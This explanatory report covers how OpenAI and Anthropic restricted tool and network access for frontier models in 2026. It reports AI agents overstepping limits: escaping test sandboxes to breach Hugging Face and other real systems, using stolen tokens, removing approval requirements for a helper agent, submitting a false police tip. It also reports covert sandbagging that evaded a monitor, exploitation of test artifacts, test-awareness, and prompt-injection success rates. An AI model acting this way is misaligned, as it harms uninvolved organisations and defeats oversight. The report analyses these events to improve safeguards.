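On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company did not wait for proof before it began to restrict network and tool access, isolate test environments and strengthen the protection of the model's weights. It also monitored every agentic use of Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, including some training.

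OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The company did not fully trust this score because the flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled.

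OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still scored 39%, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A later addition to the system card lists Astra's score as 31.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The most persuasive tests targeted real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser with some of its usual protections missing. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

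Tests by an outside company, Irregular, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Since the Critical level is about hardened targets, OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the stricter one, which committed it to stronger safeguards.

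### Would it refuse, and would it stay within scope?

OpenAI supported its case for release with two comparisons. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests of whether a model would attack something outside its assignment, Astra tried in none of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56%.

For the refusal test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that attacker's style. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from the test's design, because the attackers were trying to beat the older models. Astra's own figure is more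 useful than the comparison, and about one prompt in 12 got past its refusals. Fewer should get through in OpenAI's products, which also screen requests with classifiers that were not used in the test.

OpenAI based the scope test on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model breaks into a target and retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For some of the hardest exercises, OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where a model could reach it only by attacking a system outside its task. Astra never tried to do this, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and so had a strong incentive to look for a flag elsewhere.

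OpenAI's published figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 48% in the launch announcement to 59.6% in an updated version of the test, while Astra's is always zero. That is a large improvement on one specific temptation. The test involved just two planted services, and OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult simulated cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions greatly reduced the attacks, but cutting the connection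 would have prevented them without relying on the model to obey.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, to see what Astra would do in place of the original model. A monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is low, but the examples bear directly on access. In one run, the user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

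In another run, the user wanted a helper agent to run every hour and fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every action available to the helper and turned off the approval requirement for each one. In effect, Astra had decided what access another agent would get, and it granted more than the job needed.

### What OpenAI held back, and from whom

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying subscribers and developers were due to get access within days. For companies with an Enterprise plan, the model was off until an administrator enabled it.

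Most users could ask Astra to review code for security problems or patch a flaw, but it would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows that a flaw is real. A few alpha testers were to get Astra's help with advanced cyber work first, followed by approved defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.

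In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with the Daybreak Blue tier. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The tier still blocks most of the riskiest work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of these advanced tasks.

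Another tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI trains specifically for security research. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of the advanced requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Daybreak Blue. Applicants to either tier must undergo identity checks, accept restrictions on use and make legal declarations. From 1 September, OpenAI also required hardware security keys for individual accounts, which makes it harder for a thief to use a trusted person's access (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

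Most of these conditions limit who may use a model and what it may do for them. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers only advice about what the model may reach. It recommends running security work in a sandbox with no access to sensitive live systems or the open internet, and "strongly" encourages customers to let a second model review risky actions. A customer who ignores both recommendations could connect a model with fewer refusals to a live network. The sandbox would be better as a requirement for a model that can break into hardened software.

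Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives selected organisations a model with strong cyber abilities for defensive work. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in biology, where approved organisations can get help with research that might also be misused. All of these programmes rely on the trust-based claim in the table, which is only as good as the checks on the people and the security of their accounts.

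Everyone else's use of Astra also came with monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company added it wherever customers use Astra with tools, and that it requires significant computing power. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then review what happened and let the agent continue.

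However, the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action first, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from developers' own software, the system can send an alert but can't connect the separate requests or stop the work automatically. This kind of monitoring is well suited to a long intrusion, where stopping the tenth step still helps, but is much less useful for a bank transfer, which takes only one step.

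### Prompt injection and the agent that can pay

Prompt injection, a more ordinary danger than an attack on critical infrastructure, affects any agent that reads material from strangers. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its competitions on coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals included data theft and unauthorised payments. An estimated 8.5% of the attacks on Astra succeeded at least once within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 0.6% of attempts on Astra would succeed, nearly three times the failure rate in OpenAI's test. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, whose methods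 OpenAI also uses in training.

Failure rates this low sound safe, but an attacker can try again at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With OpenAI's figure, p is 0.0021, so the chance of at least one success is 19% after 100 attempts, 50% after 330 and 88% after 1,000.

The formula probably overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent. Superalign, a blog that relays Anthropic's own test results, reports how often attacks succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200 tries at that rate, but the actual success rate was 78.6%. In some scenarios, the model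 apparently resisted however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 tries was still 57.1%.

The same model did not fail in any of 200 attempts when it wrote code with a restricted set of terminal tools. The choice of tools therefore mattered more than the safeguards. This is good evidence for reviewing each kind of access separately, since a single robustness score for the model would have hidden the difference.

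Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a month, each with a 0.21% chance of success, and a success sends $5,000 to a thief. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.0021 × $5,000 = $10,500 a month

If the agent can pay at most $100 at a time, the expected loss falls to $210. If it can only prepare payments, and the person who approves them notices nine frauds out of ten, the expected loss is $1,050. If it can read invoices but not pay them, the direct loss is zero. The model and its failure rate are the same in every case. The message counts and dollar amounts are invented, and most real fraudsters will be less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker. Still, the calculation shows why a failure rate that is fine for an assistant that summarises invoices may be far too high for one that pays them.

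An agent with payment rights can also make mistakes when no one is attacking it. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records made errors likely. Every task had a safe solution. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI gave the models its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra's rate fell to 4.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 7.4%.

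OpenAI designed these cases to provoke failures, so the rates should be much lower in normal use. The policy's small effect on Astra matters more. The model has to interpret and apply the policy itself, and if it misjudges whether the user has authorised a purchase, it can also misjudge whether it needs to ask. A spending limit that the bank enforces doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### What the tests cannot show

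Astra's attack on the browser illustrates why OpenAI treats its capability tests as a lower bound. The attack took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Scores can also be too high, as when Astra used a remembered flaw in ExploitBench. In another case, a biology test, models had to pick out working proteins from sets of five without being told how many worked. Some early versions of Astra inferred that exactly one did, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired that test.

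A harder problem is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short.

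OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks gives a partial answer. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it unlikely that Astra improved only by behaving better when it knows it is being tested. But the method counts only awareness that appears in the written reasoning, and Astra has become better at controlling what it writes there.

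A model might also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

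Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows only that it can sandbag. The issue hardly matters for its cyber rating, because Critical is already the top level. It matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High. If a model hid its ability there, its rating would be too low and its safeguards too weak.

### Margins and stages

Developers respond to this uncertainty partly by leaving a safety margin. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches the thresholds in its framework, and in April 2026 it added a set of capability levels to track. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging that its tests can't overcome, its framework calls for a cautious estimate of the model's capabilities. The decision of 7 August followed the same approach, as OpenAI restricted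 Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting to confirm that the model had reached it.

These margins protect against severe harm. Everyday access has no comparable margins, and neither company has published the rate of unauthorised payments it would consider too high. OpenAI's reported rate of 4.3% in a difficult test is an improvement, but customers have no standard for judging whether it is good enough.

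The developers' other response is to grant access in stages. The first users can reveal problems that no test would, because they connect tools and give instructions that the testers never thought of.

Each stage has to last long enough for faults to appear. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks, it takes about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and somebody must then recognise it. Astra went from selected organisations towards all paying subscribers within days, which was long enough to catch common faults but perhaps not rare ones, or frauds that victims notice only at the end of the month. OpenAI planned to wait weeks before opening the advanced cyber work more widely, which gave it a better chance of finding such problems.

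A developer can also stage a release by adding permissions instead of users. For example, it could let an agent prepare payments for some months, compare them with what people approved, and only then let it make small payments by itself. OpenAI did something like this for Astra's cyber abilities, but it announced no similar steps for ordinary tools such as the browser.

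## Access during training and testing

A staged release limits access only from launch onwards. By then the model has usually been using tools for months, because a developer can't train a model to fix software without letting it run code, or test how well it uses a browser without giving it one. Staff also use new models inside the company before customers can. Each of these uses needs a decision about what the model can access, even if the company never releases it.

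OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the access the company gave agents during training and testing before July 2026. Agents typically got a computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Staff set network limits separately for each training run, test or other computing job. Some jobs had no internet connection or tools. Others could fetch software packages from an internal service or read web pages through a central cache.

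Even limited access of this kind let agents affect outside systems. In one research workload in May, agents using the web cache found Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack. The main model in the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review triggered by a planned release would not have covered it.

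### The gap that Apollo Research described in 2025

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apollo Research, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a model used inside an AI company may have wider permissions, weaker safeguards and less scrutiny than the released version.

The argument is that a company can use a model internally at any stage of its development, including before safety training. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to do without them. The company also has less reason to invest in safety for internal use, because customers won't see the failures and its reputation is less at risk. The most valuable internal work, automating AI research, also requires a lot of access. An agent that runs experiments needs computing power, the company's code and probably the internet.

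Stix and colleagues divide an AI system's permissions into reading, writing and executing. A coding agent might first read the company's code, then write changes, and finally merge them without human review. An agent that can merge its own changes could alter the training or oversight of its successors. Outsiders would know little about any of this, because it can happen before a model is released. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

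The paper acknowledged that much of its argument was speculative, as there was no public evidence about what internal systems could reach. Its main concerns were that a model might covertly pursue its own goals and that a company might gain great power unobserved. The incidents of 2026 supported the more ordinary part of the argument. Models ran without safeguards that customers' versions had, and monitoring didn't cover every workload that used tools. But OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that their models had been trying to complete assigned tasks, so the incidents are not evidence of hidden goals.

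To close the gap, Stix and colleagues proposed written policies on who may use an internal model and under what conditions, enforced by an Internal Deployment Team and an overseeing board. Tiers of authorised staff would help against misuse by employees, but would have done little about the July attack, in which authorised staff were running a routine test. To address that kind of attack, the policy would also have to specify what each workload may access.

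### What OpenAI approved and what its agents reached

The test was ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI later adapted for Astra. OpenAI (2026) had approved one kind of network access for it. Agents could install software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside, but they had no direct internet connection. As usual in its capability tests, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its products.

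But the package service could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in it and used them to get online by 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

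Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into accounts on four other services, using login details that were already exposed online. In two of the accounts they only read data, but they used the others to relay traffic and store data. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, which said its own platform was intact. Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but its customer data was unaffected.

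OpenAI had never approved internet access for the agents and did not know about the flaws, but it had approved a connection to a service that had internet access, so this was arguably more than a failure of containment. Only software separated the agents from the internet, and their task was to find and exploit flaws in software. A reviewer who asked only whether the agents had a direct internet connection would have approved the test. The reviewer also needed to ask what each connected service could reach, and what would happen if an agent took control of it.

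OpenAI staff also had two chances to withdraw the access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

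Restarting the tests was also an admission decision. Fixing a known flaw is good evidence that agents can't use it again, but only weak evidence that they won't find another, especially when they have just shown that they can. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not yet understand how extensively the agents were communicating with each other, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It now plans to specify who can pause a workload, isolate a system and approve its return, which apparently was not clear enough in July.

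### Anthropic's tests with an unnoticed connection

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack, and this prompted Anthropic to examine its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

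In the most serious case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another case, Claude published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, it broke into a company's web application, then stopped once it concluded the target was real. When Anthropic published its findings, it had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

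A configuration mistake gave these tests internet access. Nobody at either company had weighed the risks of that access, because they all thought the tests had none. Claude was also told in its instructions, incorrectly, that there was no internet access.

Anthropic shares the blame with Irregular. Both could have checked the network before the tests began, watched the logs as they ran, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic does not say which company was supposed to check the connection. If neither is assigned the check, each can assume the other has done it. In a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular promised a white paper and said that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments.

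Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is right because the developer supplies the model, decides to turn off its safeguards and knows better than a contractor what the model may be able to do. A partner can still do the checking, as long as the developer sees the result before the test starts.

The models were also at fault. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By 9 September, it thought that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In a simulated version of the malicious-software case, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

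By then Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It too came from a test that Irregular had built. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

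The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident with internet access that it had deliberately approved. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do if misused. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The decision to allow access therefore lacked a basic condition. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

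### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI first responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, as it explained in August. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and initially cut off all outbound network access from the environment where the agents had been running. By 25 July it had also shut down the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

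A broad pause has the advantage that nobody needs to know which workloads are dangerous. OpenAI couldn't have identified the dangerous ones on the first day, when it was still working out what its agents had done.

OpenAI then restored a more limited and secure way of running code and reviewed each workload. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Even lower-risk cyber tests were not cleared automatically. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research to the new environments, which makes sense because a long pause in that work would leave it knowing less about the models it was trying to control.

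High-risk workloads must now run inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls around them. They may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except through a cached web service when a specific task requires it. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to use that service, including to fetch live pages. The ban on indirect routes addresses the mistake in the original ExploitGym approval.

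The second condition is monitoring. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal coding agents and the largest training runs, so some workloads that used tools went unmonitored. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

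OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the agents being monitored. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and it gives research teams a reason to seek exemptions. Making monitoring a condition of access helps because teams then can't skip it to free up computing power.

The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

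This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff knew that agents were misusing the package service and let the run continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop a run. An agent could still work for up to an hour if both steps took the full 30 minutes. Stopping the agents within an hour would have made a difference at Hugging Face, where they took almost 13 hours to get from their first commands on one worker to administrator access across several clusters. But the rule only works if people answer their pagers and are willing to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

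OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a company that expands its monitoring after an attack will naturally make sure the new monitoring catches that attack, and it is harder to know whether it would catch a different one.

The procedure also delayed development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically. Two weeks later, after Anthropic had announced pauses of its own, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who wanted the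 next pause to come before a loss of control.

OpenAI has explained the conditions much more fully than how it made the decisions. It has not said who cleared each workload, what evidence they needed, or how many workloads they rejected. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee reviewed the response to the incident, but they did not necessarily approve individual workloads. The research and security teams may well have made most of those decisions. If so, the people who wanted to resume the work helped decide whether it was safe.

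### Anthropic's restrictions from July to October

Anthropic, by contrast, first stopped a narrow category of tests, then greatly expanded its restrictions over the next eleven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | All cyber evaluations | Real-time blocking and stronger isolation for internal tests; new rules for outside testers |
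| August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | A similar monitor, plus manual review for some environments |
| 9 October | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Confirmation that security and monitoring are in place |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the first two steps. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that looks for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a form of runtime authorisation, so it can prevent harm that takes only one step, which OpenAI's 30-minute rule cannot.

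Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to accept a set of practices:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape the sandbox under close supervision, so that the tester can repair any weaknesses.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution within the permitted environment.
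- The instructions state which targets, actions and networks are allowed.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run and ends it if the model exceeds them.

Anthropic advises phrasing the limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to believe that whatever it finds is simulated. In the institute's later tests of Astra, explicit rules greatly reduced attacks on outside targets, which supports this advice.

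A tester can still ask for internet access. Anthropic and the tester then work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. This criterion is sensible because it depends on what the tester can control, not only on whether the tester has a good reason for wanting access.

In April Anthropic reviewed its training environments and froze changes to them for about a month, mainly because some rewarded models for cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar misjudgement in June. Automated warnings don't help if reviewers can override them without a good reason.

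Until October, Anthropic's restrictions were mainly about hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described problems in more ordinary work, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

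On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted the form.

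Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the October cases to be minimal. That fairly describes the outcome, but in Philadelphia the website's spam filter prevented anything worse. The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and said that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to investigators.

The false tip shows the need for access review better than the more dramatic incidents do. A review of dangerous capabilities would have had no reason to stop the task, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released the year before and the task had nothing to do with hacking. The halt on cyber evaluations, which began five days later, would not have covered it either. The mistake was to let a model act on random live websites without first deciding which actions it could take there.

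In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed the security and monitoring measures. It thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But it noted that real users give ambiguous instructions every day, so a model that behaves well only when the limits are spelled out is not ready for those users.

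### Whether tests need the real internet

Tests may reveal less about how a model will behave with customers if its internet access is suspended. In July Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realistic testing against the risks of access.

Anthropic's experience shows why realistic testing matters. Its pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. When Anthropic later recreated the malicious-software incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it can't be sure what they would do on the real internet. The problems in the October report also became apparent because Claude was working on real websites. Developers who test models only in isolation may miss some faults that their customers later find.

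However, other people bear the risk. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the owners of the 15 systems never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a customer who connects an agent to a mailbox has at least chosen to do so. The developer gets the knowledge and most of the benefit, while outsiders have to deal with the damage.

Many tests also don't need the internet. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations already ran offline, and ExploitGym needed only software packages. Testing whether a model can break into a program requires a realistic program, which the tester can install locally. Live access matters more for learning how a model treats other people's websites, but a copy is often enough for that too. If Anthropic had given Claude a replica of the Philadelphia form, it could have watched Claude submit a false tip without sending one to the police. A model might notice that the site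 was a copy, but this is less likely with a simple form than with an imitation of the whole internet.

Cutting off an agent's internet access can cause problems if nobody checks that its tasks can be done offline. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent without internet access an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files stored online. The agent spent a long time trying to finish it, and its attempts included trying to get around the block.

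Training on flawed tasks may make such behaviour more common. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before that training. The simulations can't show how often this would happen in real use, but they support the rule that testers should confirm a task is solvable before they isolate the model.

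Overall, the case for no access by default is stronger, provided that testers can get exceptions. An exception makes sense when the result depends on using a live website rather than a copy. Even then, the tester can often let the model read pages while blocking forms, uploads and purchases. The network has to enforce that limit, since OpenAI's agents created a repository through a service meant for access to web content. If a test does need to change something on a real site, the site's owner should agree first, and each action should be checked before it is taken. An alert within 30 minutes would have come too late to stop the false tip, which took a single form submission.

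## What governments can require or block

Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no say in the tests that reached their systems. Governments can act on behalf of such organizations in three ways, all in use by the summer of 2026. They can require a developer to assess a model and report the results, ask to test the model before release, and forbid the release or choose who gets the model. Nearly all of these measures govern whether a model is released and who may use it. Developers and their customers still decide which tools and networks a model may reach, with a partial exception in Europe.

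### Duties to assess and report

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable.

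California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

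New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now follows California's law closely. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, so the law requires reporting but gives the state no power to block a release.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California | New York |
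|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Before or at release | Risk assessment and Model Report to the AI Office | Published framework and transparency report | Much as in California |
| Internal use | Limited, mainly the development of models meant for the EU market | Framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | Much as in California |
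| New tools for an existing model | Updated report if they materially undermine the case for accepting the risk | New report only if the model counts as substantially modified | Much as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The state laws go further on internal use. Large developers in California must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The duties under EU law depend on whether a model is on the EU market or on its way there, so they largely don't cover a research prototype that the company never means to release, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

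No official has to approve any of these reports before a release. Since August 2026, EU law has allowed the Commission to demand access to a released model to evaluate it, and to require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while California could claim at most $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change a decision about a launch, so California's law depends more on embarrassment than on punishment. The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury noted that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

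### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the EU code and California's law. It covers less extreme disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, and its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that diverts payments from ordinary inboxes would still have to cause enormous losses to qualify. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI describes its work on both as largely exploratory.

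For each covered model, OpenAI has to write down why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. This could be useful for decisions about access. If the reasoning assumes that the model has no internet connection, the list of conditions should include an internet connection, and anyone who later proposes one can see that the earlier approval would no longer hold.

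OpenAI must also update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The three examples given are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a use of the model, or an integration into OpenAI's own systems, that materially increases risk. The last example is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a review of new access, because it can apply even when the model hasn't changed.

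The duty covers only models subject to the EU Act, and OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is material. It doesn't apply when a customer connects the model to a payroll system, because that doesn't integrate the model into OpenAI's own systems. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to delay an integration until the new report is ready.

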